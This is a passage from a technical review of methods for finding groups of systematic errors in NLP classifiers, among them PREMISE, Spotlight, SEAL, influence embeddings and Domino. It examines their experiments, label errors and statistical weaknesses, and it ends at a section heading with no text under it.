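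PREMISE had an F1 above 0.92 throughout. Most of the seven rival methods got worse quickly as the patterns got longer, often because they returned hundreds or thousands of overlapping fragments. Without the Fisher test, PREMISE's F1 fell to between 0.3 and 0.4, as expected from the arithmetic above.

However, the planted groups suited the method. Each was a combination of words, the only kind of group PREMISE can express, and the researchers chose words that never occurred together in the original sentences. A real failure group may have no distinctive phrase, or its phrase may also be common in texts the classifier handles well.

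### Questions about pictures

Hedderich and colleagues tested their method on two models that answer questions about images. Visual7W, from 2016, picked the correct answer from four options 54% of the time. LXMERT, from 2019, scored 70% on a different dataset.

The number of patterns that each method returned shows why they cared about redundancy:

| Method | Patterns for Visual7W | Patterns for LXMERT |
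|---|---|---|
| PREMISE | 55 (29 linked to errors) | 75 (41 linked to errors) |
| Decision tree | 4,309 | 3,371 |
| SPuManTE, a statistical pattern miner | 575 | 951 |

A person can read 29 patterns in a few minutes. For Visual7W, they included "how many", "what color", "left to" and "on wall hanging", which point to trouble with counting, colours and positions. LXMERT also had trouble with "how many" questions, but PREMISE found no colour or position patterns for it. The researchers took this as a sign that the newer model had improved in those two areas.

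These findings were not very surprising. Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) later noted in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* that other researchers had already identified the counting problem by hand. PREMISE found it without being told to look for it, which is evidence that the method works but not that it finds errors people miss.

The patterns linked to correct answers were less predictable, and a researcher who searched only the errors would have missed them. Visual7W did well on questions containing "clock" and "time" because its vocabulary was too small to contain most clock times. The correct answer in the dataset was therefore usually "unknown word", and the model was marked correct for choosing it. It also did well on questions about who took a photo, because the answer was nearly always "photographer".

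### A model that met the Bible

The best evidence for PREMISE comes from named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations. Hedderich and colleagues used a model with an F1 of 0.93 on the news dataset it was trained on, but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, which has a wider range of sources. They ran PREMISE on 16,000 sentences with 23,000 different words, and it returned 190 patterns in under four hours on an ordinary computer. Anchors, a method that explains one prediction at a time, took several days on a graphics processor and produced 4,100 patterns.

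Several patterns revealed causes of error that weren't apparent from the drop in the score. One consisted of the codes that OntoNotes uses in place of brackets, which the model had not encountered before. Another was "Wall Street", which the two datasets label differently. A third contained names such as God, Jesus and Samuel. OntoNotes includes Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names, so the model lost marks for correctly finding them.

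To test whether the patterns were useful, the researchers then took the 50 that saved the most bits and sampled up to five training sentences containing each, 240 in all. Training the model further on these sentences raised its F1 from 0.61 to 0.67, while training it on randomly chosen sentences raised it to only 0.62. Over 20 repetitions with different random draws, the standard errors were 0.005 or less, so luck can't explain the gap. The patterns marked something that the model could learn from a few examples.

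Some of that gain probably comes from the model adapting to OntoNotes' annotation practices, including leaving biblical names unlabelled, which would make it worse at finding names in other text. The patterns and the final scores also appear to come from the same development sentences, which would inflate the gain somewhat.

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later used PREMISE to compare two sets of texts generated by large language models, instead of right and wrong answers. When the prompt asked for a story about a doctor and gave the doctor the surname Smith, PREMISE picked out the words "He" and "he". A closer look showed that the share of female doctors had fallen from 73% to 1%.

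In the same study, the method missed a shift from 50% to 60% male doctors, though it caught larger ones. On phrases of up to ten words its F1 was 0.37, usually because it found most but not all of a phrase. The other methods that could process that much text scored 0. The study also tested whether word patterns help people notice differences between texts. Of 50 participants, about a quarter noticed unaided that stories about farms in Kansas and Kenya mentioned different crops, and 54% reported differences that weren't systematic. Seeing the pattern raised the success rate considerably. That is encouraging for error analysis, but these participants only had to notice a difference, not explain it.

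### Learning rules, then using them to repair the model

PREMISE and iSEA work mostly with the words on the page. The program that Gao and colleagues built could also use parts of speech and broader dictionary terms, such as "American state" for "Texas". For questions about images it had an automatic caption and a list of the objects in the picture as well. The program then learned rules in rounds:

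1. Choose the 100 attributes with the strongest statistical link to errors.
2. Run a rule learner that keeps only rules at least 60% of whose examples are errors.
3. Remove the examples those rules cover, and start again with newly chosen attributes, for up to 50 rounds.
4. Test the rules on a tenth of the data that the learner hasn't seen, and drop any that fall below 60% there.

The last step is a safeguard that neither iSEA nor PREMISE has, but it can't have done much for RoBERTa on the commonsense quiz, because the rules cover so few questions. The coverage figures for the rules about American states, kitchens and birds are 4.24%, 1.41% and 1.06%, exactly what 12, 4 and 3 errors out of 283 would give. The quiz has 1,221 development questions, so 283 errors would mean an accuracy of 77%, which is plausible for this model. If there were 283 errors, the rule about American states, the most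 striking one, rests on about 17 questions. A rule that covers four questions would on average have less than one in the held-out tenth.

The other model was ViLBERT, which answers questions about images. The program learned 404 rules for it, which covered only 14.1% of its errors. Many of the rules concerned reading text in a picture. For example, the model was wrong on 82.7% of "what" questions that mentioned a letter and 90.7% of "what time" questions about images containing a clock.

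Questions about clocks and time looked easy for Visual7W and very hard for ViLBERT. The words were the same, but the accepted answer was "unknown word" in one dataset and "5:40" in the other.

Some rules exposed faults outside the model. Rules about "where" questions picked out reasonable answers that were scored as wrong, such as "table" when the expected answer was "on desk". Another rule collected questions about taste and smell, including one that asked what a city smells like and had "exhaust" as its expected answer. Gao and colleagues concluded that these were bad questions.

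They then used the rules to improve both models. For ViLBERT, they sent questions that matched one of 40 text-reading rules to a second model specialised for reading text. Accuracy on the main test set rose from 69.64% to 69.82%. The rules applied to less than 4% of the questions, which limited the possible gain.

For RoBERTa, the researchers picked 11 rules that were easy to interpret and trained the model on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the same subjects, before training it on the quiz again. Its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.45%, or about four more correct answers on a test of 1,140 questions, which could easily be due to chance. They also report no comparison with random Wikipedia sentences, so even a real gain might have come from the additional training text rather than the choice of subjects.

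### Why a shared word is not a shared cause

As with the topic words at Salesforce, a word that marks a failure group may have little to do with why the model fails. It may only be correlated with a label. *Competency Problems*, a 2021 paper on such correlations, tested whether single words in SNLI, the collection of caption pairs, appeared with one label more often than chance would predict, and a very large number did. The test accounts for how often a word occurs, because a slight imbalance in a common word can be better evidence of a correlation than a strong imbalance in a rare one.

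A search over words can flag a word only because it often appears with a label that the model often gets wrong. Suppose an NLI model gets 20% of contradictions wrong and 5% of everything else. With equal numbers of the three labels, its overall error rate is 10%. If 70% of the pairs containing some word are contradictions, the model will get 15.5% of those pairs wrong, and the search will flag the word, even though the word itself may not cause any of these errors. Comparing error rates only among contradictions would remove the effect. Neither iSEA nor PREMISE does this automatically, though iSEA displays the mix of labels in a group.

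*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats causes more precisely by defining two probabilities for a word and a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced the word. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text would produce the label. In "not good", the word "not" is necessary for the unfavourable label, but it is far from sufficient, since "not bad" is favourable.

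The paper applies these ideas to labels, but they carry over to errors. If Alice had replaced "island" with "town" in the pair about Milos, the model would presumably still have lacked the location of Milos and made the same error, so "island" would have failed the test of necessity. Replacing "isis" in a neutral news report, by contrast, might well have corrected the prediction. Errudite's rewrite rules can make such replacements across a whole group at once, so they could test whether a word found by a search matters. None of the word-search papers reports doing this.

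The surprises these searches produced included unlabelled Bible passages, bracket codes, an answer that meant "unknown word" and a scoring rule that rejected reasonable answers. These were useful to find, and few people would have thought to look for them, but most of the surprises did not concern the model's understanding of language. Such faults leave a distinctive word behind because a dataset's quirks tend to be attached to particular sources and formats.

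A search over words misses many failures of understanding. A model that has learned little geography will make mistakes about Milos, Nairobi and the Rhine, but each name may occur only once or twice. Broader terms from a dictionary can group some of these names, as they did for American states, but only into categories the dictionary already contains. A set of words also doesn't record their order. Yuan and colleagues contrast the criticism "This is not her best work" with a sentence that calls the work her best and adds that it is "not to be missed". Every word of the criticism also occurs in the praise, so any rule that only requires certain words to be present will match the praise if it matches the criticism.

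## Could a model's internal representations sort its errors into groups?

A search over words can't connect a model's mistakes about "Milos", "Nairobi" and "the Rhine", because the words are different, but the model's own embeddings might. A text classifier computes its prediction entirely from the embedding in its last hidden layer, so if it is wrong about one text, it may also be wrong about texts with similar embeddings. A program can look for such groups of errors without being given any words to search for.

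*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, gives a reason to expect failure groups to show up in the last layer's embeddings. Suppose a model recognises one kind of unfavourable review much less often than another. Because its predictions depend only on these embeddings, the two kinds must have different distributions of embeddings, which gives a clustering program a chance to separate them. Sohoni and colleagues used this idea in a method called GEORGE, which clusters the examples of each class separately and then retrains the model to do better on its worst clusters. They tested it on images.

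Even if the argument is correct, the two kinds could be close together, and a person who looks at one cluster might not be able to tell what its members share.

### A movable region

GEORGE divides up the whole embedding space. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searched only for the places where the model does badly. Their program moves a ball-shaped region, the spotlight, around the space and changes its width to make the average loss inside as high as possible. Each example gets a weight that depends on how close it is to the centre:

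kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the example's embedding, μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ sets its width, with a larger τ giving a narrower region. The program then solves this problem, where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i:

maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σ kᵢ over μ and τ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

Requiring a total weight of at least S keeps the program from shrinking the spotlight onto the single worst example. Suppose τ is 0.25, so that weights fall to zero at a distance of 2 from the centre. A review at the centre has a loss of 2.0 and a weight of 1. Two reviews at a distance of 1 have losses of 1.0 and 3.0 and weights of 0.75 each. A fourth, at a distance of 3, has a loss of 5.0 and a weight of 0. The total weight is 2.5 and the weighted average loss is 2.0. A narrow spotlight on the fourth review alone would have an average loss of 5.0, but its total weight would be only 1, which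 is too low if S is 2.

The program starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset and adjusts μ and τ in 5,000 small steps, each in a direction that improves the result. It replaces the hard limit on size with a penalty for spotlights smaller than S + w, and shrinks w as it goes. At first the penalty applies to any spotlight smaller than the dataset, and by the end only to those below about 1.05 × S. (The printed formula would also penalize spotlights that are too large. This contradicts the description, so the formula is probably a misprint.) The search can settle on a good region and miss a better one elsewhere, but it is fast, taking under a minute per spotlight on one graphics processor.

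To find a second group, the program reduces each example's loss in proportion to its weight in the first spotlight, then searches again. The loss of an example at the centre drops to zero, and an example with half the top weight keeps half its loss.

Someone still has to choose the spotlight size, S. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and judged the results by eye. The smallest spotlights were too selective to show a pattern, and the largest were too mixed. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for everything else, because people can find a pattern by looking through images but need summary statistics for text.

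### Spanish reviews, novels and returned goods

The main text experiment used Amazon reviews, counting four or five stars as favourable and one or two as unfavourable. The classifier was a public DistilBERT model trained on sentences from film reviews, taken from the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Its training therefore hadn't covered product reviews or longer texts.

d'Eon and colleagues ran the Spotlight on 20,000 reviews. They had trouble seeing patterns by reading the reviews with the highest weights, so they listed the words that were most over-represented in each spotlight compared with the whole sample.

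| Spotlight | Their description | Average length | Some over-represented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spanish | 79.1 | que, como, y, las, es, por |
| 2 | Novels | 88.7 | super, wearing, job, bigger, killing, slip |
| 3 | Customer service | 80.7 | problem, returned, que, unfortunately, returning, las |

The group of Spanish reviews is the best find. The model consistently classified them as unfavourable, which makes sense for a model trained only on English. Few people would have thought to check for Spanish in a dataset of English-language reviews, and a developer can act on it immediately by filtering out the Spanish reviews or adding Spanish training data.

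The other two are less clear. None of the ten words listed for the second spotlight relates to books, so "novels" must have come from reading the reviews. The third list contains "que" and "las", so the customer-service group seems to include some Spanish reviews.

A list of over-represented words also doesn't show how much of the group those words describe. Suppose 1% of the sample, or 200 reviews, were in Spanish, and the first spotlight covered all of them. They could make up at most a fifth of the spotlight, because its total weight had to be at least 1,000. "Que" would still be up to 20 times as common there as in the whole sample and would top the list, so the spotlight could reasonably be named for its Spanish reviews even though it was mostly English.

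d'Eon and colleagues ran GEORGE's clustering step on the same embeddings as a comparison. It produced 11 clusters, and they examined the three with the highest losses. One contained wordy unfavourable reviews of novels and films, much like the second spotlight. Another consisted entirely of favourable reviews, many of them Spanish. The last held 0.5% of the data and they couldn't summarise it. So two methods picked out Spanish and wordy fiction reviews, though the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both used the same embeddings from the same model.

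The Spanish cluster shows how the methods differ. A model that classifies every Spanish review as unfavourable is right about the complaints, so all its errors on Spanish are favourable reviews. GEORGE handles each class separately, and it isolated the class that contained the errors. The Spotlight uses labels only through the loss, so it can find a group that spans classes. "Spanish reviews" describes the problem better than "favourable reviews, many of them Spanish".

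Using labels works better in other cases. Suppose a model can't detect sarcasm and classifies sarcastic complaints as praise. Their embeddings will lie among those of sincere praise, which the model gets right, so a spotlight there will have a low average loss. Among reviews labelled unfavourable, though, the sarcastic ones stand apart from ordinary complaints. More generally, d'Eon and colleagues concede that a model's biased representation may hide an important problem, and they warn that a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has no systematic errors.

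They also compared the Spotlight with an ordinary clustering method that divided the Amazon reviews into 20 groups without using the losses. Two of those clusters had a higher average loss than the first spotlight, but both were smaller. On the three other datasets in this test, none of which involved text classification, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster.

### SQuAD and toxic comments

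The Spotlight did worse on question answering, and d'Eon and colleagues published the result partly to show that they hadn't reported only favourable results. They used a DistilBERT model trained on SQuAD and 10,386 question-answer pairs. One difficulty was choosing which embeddings to search, because a question-answering model makes a prediction for every word in the passage and has no single embedding for the question as a whole, whereas a sentiment model has one embedding per review. They used the embedding of a marker that the model places at the start of every input, although the task doesn't require that marker to summarise the question.

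The spotlights favoured questions from the Wikipedia articles on packet switching, a way of sending data through networks, and civil disobedience. These two articles had the highest losses, and the program had no information about which article a question came from. But averaging the loss for each article would also have found them, since SQuAD records the titles.

d'Eon and colleagues found little meaning in the groups beyond their broad topics. For example, the second spotlight's typical words were "touchdowns", "passes" and "receptions", from American football, but its typical articles were on civil disobedience, comb jellies and the Yuan dynasty. The researchers called these results ambiguous and thought a richer embedding would probably be necessary.

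Yu and colleagues later ran the Spotlight on a BERT model that detects toxic online comments, searching the toxic and non-toxic comments separately. Among toxic comments, it found a group on which the model was 48.6% accurate, compared with 61.2% overall. Among non-toxic comments, it failed to find a group with unusually many errors, since accuracy was 91.0% inside the group it found and 90.9% overall. Yu and colleagues' own method did find such a group of non-toxic comments, with 60.8% accuracy.

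One possible explanation is that the Spotlight maximises loss instead of error rate. If a model gets nine comments in a hundred wrong, those errors add 0.41 to the average loss when each has a loss of 4.6, but only 0.07 when each has a loss of 0.8. The search can therefore select a region of unusually confident mistakes even if that region has no more mistakes than any other.

### SEAL: cluster the errors, then ask a language model for a name

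The Spotlight leaves the naming to a person. Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *SEAL*, handed that job to GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Nazneen Rajani had also worked on Robustness Gym and iSEA. SEAL works as follows:

1. Compute the classifier's loss on every text and keep the top 2%.
2. Cluster the embeddings of those texts with k-means++. This program picks a number of starting points spread across the space, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its texts and repeats.
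3. Split any group of more than 25 texts into smaller ones.
4. Give GPT-3 the texts in each group and ask for a short, precise label based on their topics or concepts.
5. Find all the texts in the evaluation data that match the label, and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

SEAL includes step 3 because GPT-3 gave larger groups names like "customer reviews of products", which apply to the whole dataset. SEAL can also use an image generator to make a picture of the group, to help users who are unfamiliar with its subject, such as frozen custard.

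In a two-way task, every wrong answer has a loss above 0.69 and every right answer has a loss below it. The three classifiers that Rajani and colleagues tested were wrong on 5% to 14% of the reviews, so the top 2% of losses contained only errors. Steps 1 to 4 therefore ignore the reviews that the classifier got right, which is also a fault of reading errors by hand. Step 5 adds those reviews back, provided the matching is accurate. Rajani and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a review matched a label such as "adventure movie reviews".

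They tested an ALBERT model on Yelp reviews and two DistilBERT models on Amazon and IMDB film reviews. The last two columns below are calculated from the sizes and accuracies they report.

| Group name from GPT-3 | Reviews | Accuracy | Errors, about | Errors expected at the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yelp, 95% overall** | | | | |
| Clubs | 574 | 90% | 57 | 29 |
| Movie theaters | 231 | 85% | 35 | 12 |
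| Dentists | 69 | 88% | 8 | 3 |
| Chain restaurants | 61 | 88% | 7 | 3 |
| Frozen custard | 37 | 83% | 6 | 2 |
| Waterfront businesses | 11 | 72% | 3 | fewer than 1 |
| **Amazon, 89% overall** | | | | |
| Bath products | 78 | 79% | 16 | 9 |
| Vacuum cleaners | 34 | 76% | 8 | 4 |
| The book *Eragon* | 28 | 67% | 9 | 3 |
| SD cards | 13 | 61% | 5 | 1 |
| **IMDB, 86% overall** | | | | |
| Films starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% | 135 | 90 |
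| Adventure films | 583 | 81% | 111 | 82 |
| Foreign films | 262 | 80% | 52 | 37 |
| "Stranger" in the title | 121 | 76% | 29 | 17 |
| Films with psychopaths | 94 | 78% | 21 | 13 |
| Mystery films | 72 | 75% | 18 | 10 |

Only three of these groups are more than 20 points below the overall accuracy, the margin that Johnson and colleagues gave as an example. They are waterfront businesses, *Eragon* and SD cards, and each has fewer than 30 reviews. The large groups have enough reviews to rule out chance, but most are 5 to 10 points below the overall accuracy. If SEAL used the standard IMDB test set of 25,000 reviews, the six film groups together contain about a tenth of that model's errors, or less if they overlap.

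If the model's true error rate on reviews of waterfront businesses were 5%, the chance of three or more errors in 11 reviews would be about 1.5%. But if SEAL had formed 20 unrelated groups of that size with the same true error rate, the chance of three or more errors in at least one of them would be about 26%, because of the multiple-testing problem. Rajani and colleagues don't say how many groups they examined. For IMDB, the top 2% of 25,000 reviews is 500, and splitting them into groups of no more than 25 gives at least 20 groups, of which the table shows six.

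They left out the rest because their names were generic. That is reasonable in a tool, since a name like "book reviews" doesn't help the user, but it means the table can't show how often SEAL produces a usable group.

The 1.5% is also hard to trust because SEAL named the group using reviews that the classifier got wrong, and those reviews count towards the group's errors. If GPT-3 based the name on two of the three errors, only nine reviews and one error would be new evidence, and at least one error in nine reviews would happen by chance 37% of the time. A fair test needs waterfront reviews that SEAL hasn't seen.

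### A topic is not a cause

The names also don't explain the errors, because SEAL's prompt asks GPT-3 for topics. Rajani and colleagues print two chain-restaurant reviews that were favourable but that the model called unfavourable. One writer had expected a Mexican chain to be "okay, nothing great" and was pleased with the lunch prices. The other had hesitated between two doughnut shops and then found a bargain. Low expectations followed by a pleasant surprise would confuse a sentiment model in a review of any kind of business.

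Rajani and colleagues describe this pattern in a walk-through of the tool. A user reads the reviews with the highest losses, notices that many customers had expected worse, and looks for similar reviews on a map of the embeddings. This grouping is the user's idea, and GPT-3 had put such reviews under "chain restaurants".

They also offer a theorem that a small change in the data will change SEAL's labels only slightly, and take it to mean that two people using different splits of a dataset would get similar labels. The theorem doesn't support that, because it covers only datasets that differ in far fewer than √n examples (about 158 for 25,000 reviews), and two separate splits differ in nearly all of them. It also assumes that the clustering is the best possible, which k-means++ doesn't guarantee.

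SEAL gave developers a convenient first look at a sentiment model's worst errors, along with names for the error groups that they could check. Rajani and colleagues did not test it on tasks that depend on grammar or function words, such as "not" and "without".

### Wrong for the same reason

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Wang, Adebayo and colleagues tried to group errors by cause. They called a slice coherent if its errors were "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples pushed the model towards them.

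Their method rests on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example z would change if the developer removed one training example z′ and trained the model again:

influence of z′ on z = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each of the model's parameters, how the loss on z would change if that parameter increased slightly. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. A full explanation of one prediction would list the influence of every training example, which is far too long to cluster. Wang and colleagues therefore compress each example's gradient into an influence embedding of 100 numbers. Multiplying two examples' embeddings number by number and adding up the results gives an estimate of one example's influence on the other. Examples with similar embeddings have similar full explanations, so the researchers run k-means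 on the embeddings.

The formula becomes simpler if only the model's final layer counts. Two examples then tend to land in the same slice when this product is large:

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

Here x is the example's ordinary embedding, y is its correct label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and p is the probabilities the model gave each class. The first factor measures whether the model made the same mistake on both texts, and the second measures whether the texts have similar embeddings, as in the Spotlight.

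Suppose a model sorts news stories and gives two business stories a 90% chance of being world news and a 10% chance of being business. For each story, y − p is −0.9 for world and +0.9 for business, so the first factor is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. If one of them is paired instead with a business story that the model gives a 95% chance of being business and 5% of being world, the first factor drops to 0.09. If it is paired with a world story that the model gives a 90% chance of being business, the first factor is −1.62. So unless the embeddings differ a great deal, the method will group examples with the same label and the same wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because other methods needed a hand-tuned setting to achieve it.

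### Nine slices, or a table of confusions?

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model trained on AG News, a set of news stories labeled world, sports, business, or science and technology. The model got 475 of the 7,600 test stories wrong. They asked for 25 slices and kept those with at least 10 stories and at most 10% accuracy. The nine slices that qualified contained 452 stories, on which the model's accuracy was 3%, and included 438 of the 475 errors (92%).

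A group with 6% support covers 92% of the errors, which is excellent by the measures used so far, but the useless group in the invented table, which consisted of every sentence the model got wrong, had similar numbers. A method with access to the correct labels can always collect the errors. It is useful only if a developer can learn something new from how it divides them.

With four classes, there are 12 ways to confuse one with another. Wang and colleagues report that the most common errors were technology stories classified as business (30% of errors) and business stories classified as technology (25%). Eight of the 12 kinds of confusion account for about 97% of the errors. So a developer who sorted the errors by label and prediction would get eight groups with 0% accuracy and slightly better coverage than the nine slices, without computing any influence.

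The slices that Wang and colleagues describe in detail match this simple table closely:

| Slice | Stories | Accuracy | Errors in the matching confusion, from the reported percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stories called business | 139 | 3% | about 142 |
| Business stories called world news | 45 | 0% | about 49 |
| Business stories called sports | 20 | 10% | about 19 |

The caption and the text disagree about the slice in the last row. The caption gives "world" as the usual prediction, which would mean that the method had split one kind of confusion into two slices, while the text describes the slice as business stories called sports. The text is more likely to be right, because the caption implies 63 business stories called world news (45 plus 18), and the reported percentage allows only about 49. If so, these three slices correspond almost exactly to three cells of the table.

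The method can reveal more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one slice mixed vine snakes with analog clocks. To explain a slice, Wang and colleagues look for its opponents, the training examples that most increased the loss on it. For ImageNet they simplified this by searching the test photographs instead, as if the model had trained on them. All the opponents they found for this slice showed a clock hand, which looks something like a thin snake. Sorting the errors by label would have split the slice in two and hidden this connection. For ImageNet they also used more of the network than the top two layers they used for AG News.

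Reading the AG News slices can still suggest a cause for the errors. The business stories that BERT mislabeled as world news were about the British grocer Tesco, a Nigerian claim against Shell and a threatened strike by cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may apply the world news label to any text that names a country. Testing this would require all the business stories that name a country, including those BERT got right, and they don't report such a test. They also don't show the slice's opponents, which would be world stories full of country names if the idea is correct.

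Developers also can't use the slices to flag unlabelled stories that the model is likely to misclassify, because an influence embedding depends on the loss, and computing the loss requires the correct label. But a spotlight, once found, is a centre and a width, so a developer can check whether a new, unlabelled text falls inside it.

### When the label is the mistake

The most confident errors often turned out to be labeling mistakes. The loss is high both when the model is badly wrong and when it is confidently right but the label is wrong.

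d'Eon and colleagues found that the Amazon reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled. One called a CD a waste of money and said that one star was too high, but had a rating of four or five stars. SEAL gave some groups names such as "terrible food" and "trashy movies" although every review in them had a favourable label, and Rajani and colleagues found that many of those labels were wrong. The largest AG News slice they describe, with 139 stories, included reports on Google's desktop search and Intel's profits. Wang and colleagues thought these might be mislabelled, but a story about Intel's profits is reasonably both business and technology, and the dataset allows only one.

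Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, looked for label errors by ranking test examples by loss and having five crowd workers check each of the top ones. An earlier method had picked out 1,310 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, and the workers upheld the original label for 59% of them. Ranking by loss was much better at finding bad labels. Of the 1,310 reviews with the highest loss, the workers upheld the label for only 32%. On Amazon reviews ranked by loss, they upheld 36%.

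The two thirds may include labels that weren't plainly wrong, because Chong and colleagues also counted a label as an error if the workers reached no majority. Of the 541 doubtful labels that the earlier method had found on IMDB, the workers agreed on a replacement for only 183. Many of the others were probably mixed reviews with no clear right answer, which can also cause a model to have a high loss on them.

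SEAL starts from the top 2% of losses, where wrong labels collect. Its IMDB model was weaker than the one Chong and colleagues used, so more of its high losses must have been the model's own mistakes, but much of what SEAL clustered may still have been wrongly labelled. The Spotlight is partly protected from isolated wrong labels, because it needs a whole region with a high average loss and those labels tend to be scattered. It has no protection against a consistent labelling habit, because that can affect a whole region.

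Discarding the examples with the highest losses wouldn't solve this. When Chong and colleagues swapped labels at random, the bad labels had distinctively high losses. The losses of real labelling mistakes overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled examples, because people tend to mislabel texts that are confusing anyway.

As a model improves, wrong labels in the test set can account for a larger share of its measured errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Correcting them didn't change which models ranked highest, but if a model had a measured error rate of 5% on such a test set, wrong labels could cause up to two thirds of those errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported* (2024) later used groups of large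 language models to check language datasets, estimated that between 6% and 21% of labels were wrong, and found that model performance was up to 15% higher under accurate evaluation.

### Asking a person which errors belong together

All of these methods group the errors first and leave a person to interpret the groups afterwards. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, called this unsupervised approach challenging and had a person guide the grouping instead. The person labels whether a comment belongs to a given slice. The program trains a small classifier on these labels, then picks the comments with the least certain predictions for the person to label next.

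They tested this on toxic comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta that is far larger than BERT. The slices were tags already in the data, so no one had to answer questions live. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred answers. Some slices defined by readers' reactions, such as comments that people disagreed with or found sad, barely improved with fewer than 1,000 answers. A carefully tuned neural network did better on the "disagree" slice, reaching 85.8% accuracy with 250 answers out of a possible 12,504. Accuracy can make a result like this look better than it is, because if four comments in five lay outside the slice, a program that always answered "no" would score 80%.

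Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, because comments about Christians tend to share words, while the comments people disagree with can be about anything. So even with a much larger model, the groups that were easiest to recover from the embeddings were largely ones a keyword search would have found.

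## How coherent were the discovered groups when someone measured them?

People or GPT-3 gave the groups names such as "novels" and "chain restaurants" after reading them. Anyone who reads twenty reviews in search of a theme will probably find one, so a name is weak evidence that a group is coherent. Measuring coherence requires an answer to check the group against. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, built datasets in which they already knew where the model failed, and counted how often a program found those places. Hua and colleagues tried something similar on text, using grammatical features that software can detect. Johnson and colleagues had people describe the groups and then checked whether the descriptions were true, though only with photographs.

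### Domino sorts by content and by mistake

Domino, the program that Eyuboglu and colleagues tested, groups examples by their embedding, their correct label and the model's prediction, all at once. It treats the dataset as a mixture of slices. Each slice has a size, a cloud of embeddings with a centre and a spread, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program looks for the slices that make the actual data most probable, by maximising this log-likelihood:

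ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here i indexes the examples and j the slices. P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in slice j, zᵢ is the example's embedding, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The program alternates between estimating the probability that each example belongs to each slice and recomputing every slice's centre, spread and mixes of labels and predictions from its probable members. Once these values stabilise, it reports the slices in which predictions and labels differ most.

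The exponent γ sets how much the mistakes count compared with the content. Suppose a classifier called an unfavourable review favourable, and the review could belong to either of two equally large slices. The review's embedding is four times as probable in slice A, where half the reviews are unfavourable and the classifier calls half of them favourable. In slice B, 90% of the reviews are unfavourable and the classifier calls 90% favourable. With γ = 1, A scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 and B scores 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the review more probably belongs to A, where the content is more similar. With γ = 10, Domino's default, A's score falls to about 0.000004 and B's to 0.12, so the review is assigned to B, where most reviews are misclassified in the same way.

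Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings. In each one, a model did worse on a slice whose members they knew, because the slice was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation the model relied on. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. All the settings used photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity, so the 36% doesn't carry over to text.

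Domino's tests on photographs are still relevant to the text tools, because the Spotlight and GEORGE both searched the classifier's own last layer. In the tests with trained models, general-purpose embeddings from other networks did much better than that layer. On average, the share of a slice's top ten examples that belonged to the slice the researchers were looking for was about 15 percentage points higher.

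They also tried a naive method that sorts examples by correct label and prediction, like the table of confusions for AG News. It beat Domino on slices where a correlation did not hold. If a bird detector relies on the sky, its false alarms are mostly pictures of sky without birds, so they fall in one cell of the table and can be found without embeddings. A text classifier that relies on a single word would make the same kind of error.

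### Edisa drops the need for a label

Domino's slices, like the ones built from influence embeddings, depend on the correct label. Hua and colleagues changed the mixture model so that it could also sort unlabelled text, and called the result Edisa. It maximises:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(eᵢ | Sⱼ)^λₑ · P(pᵢ | Sⱼ)^λₚ

pᵢ lists the model's probability for each label, so Edisa can distinguish confident predictions from less confident ones, whereas Domino's version has only the chosen label. eᵢ is the correct label minus those probabilities, the same y − p that largely determined which AG News stories were grouped together. The exponents are weights, and γ is now the weight on the embedding, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising Domino's γ.

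For a new text, Edisa sums the probabilities of the possible values of e within each slice. When a sentiment model gives a review a 90% chance of being favourable, for example, e is (0.9, −0.9) if the review is really unfavourable and (−0.1, 0.1) if it is favourable, with the unfavourable label listed first. The text's slice then depends mostly on its embedding and the model's confidence.

A developer first fits the slices on labelled validation data and marks those with low accuracy, such as under 50%, as error slices. Edisa then flags any new text that falls into one of them. Hua and colleagues recommend a validation set at least twice the size of the data to be checked, so the tool requires a lot of labelling even though it is meant to save work.

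### Did Edisa beat the least confident predictions?

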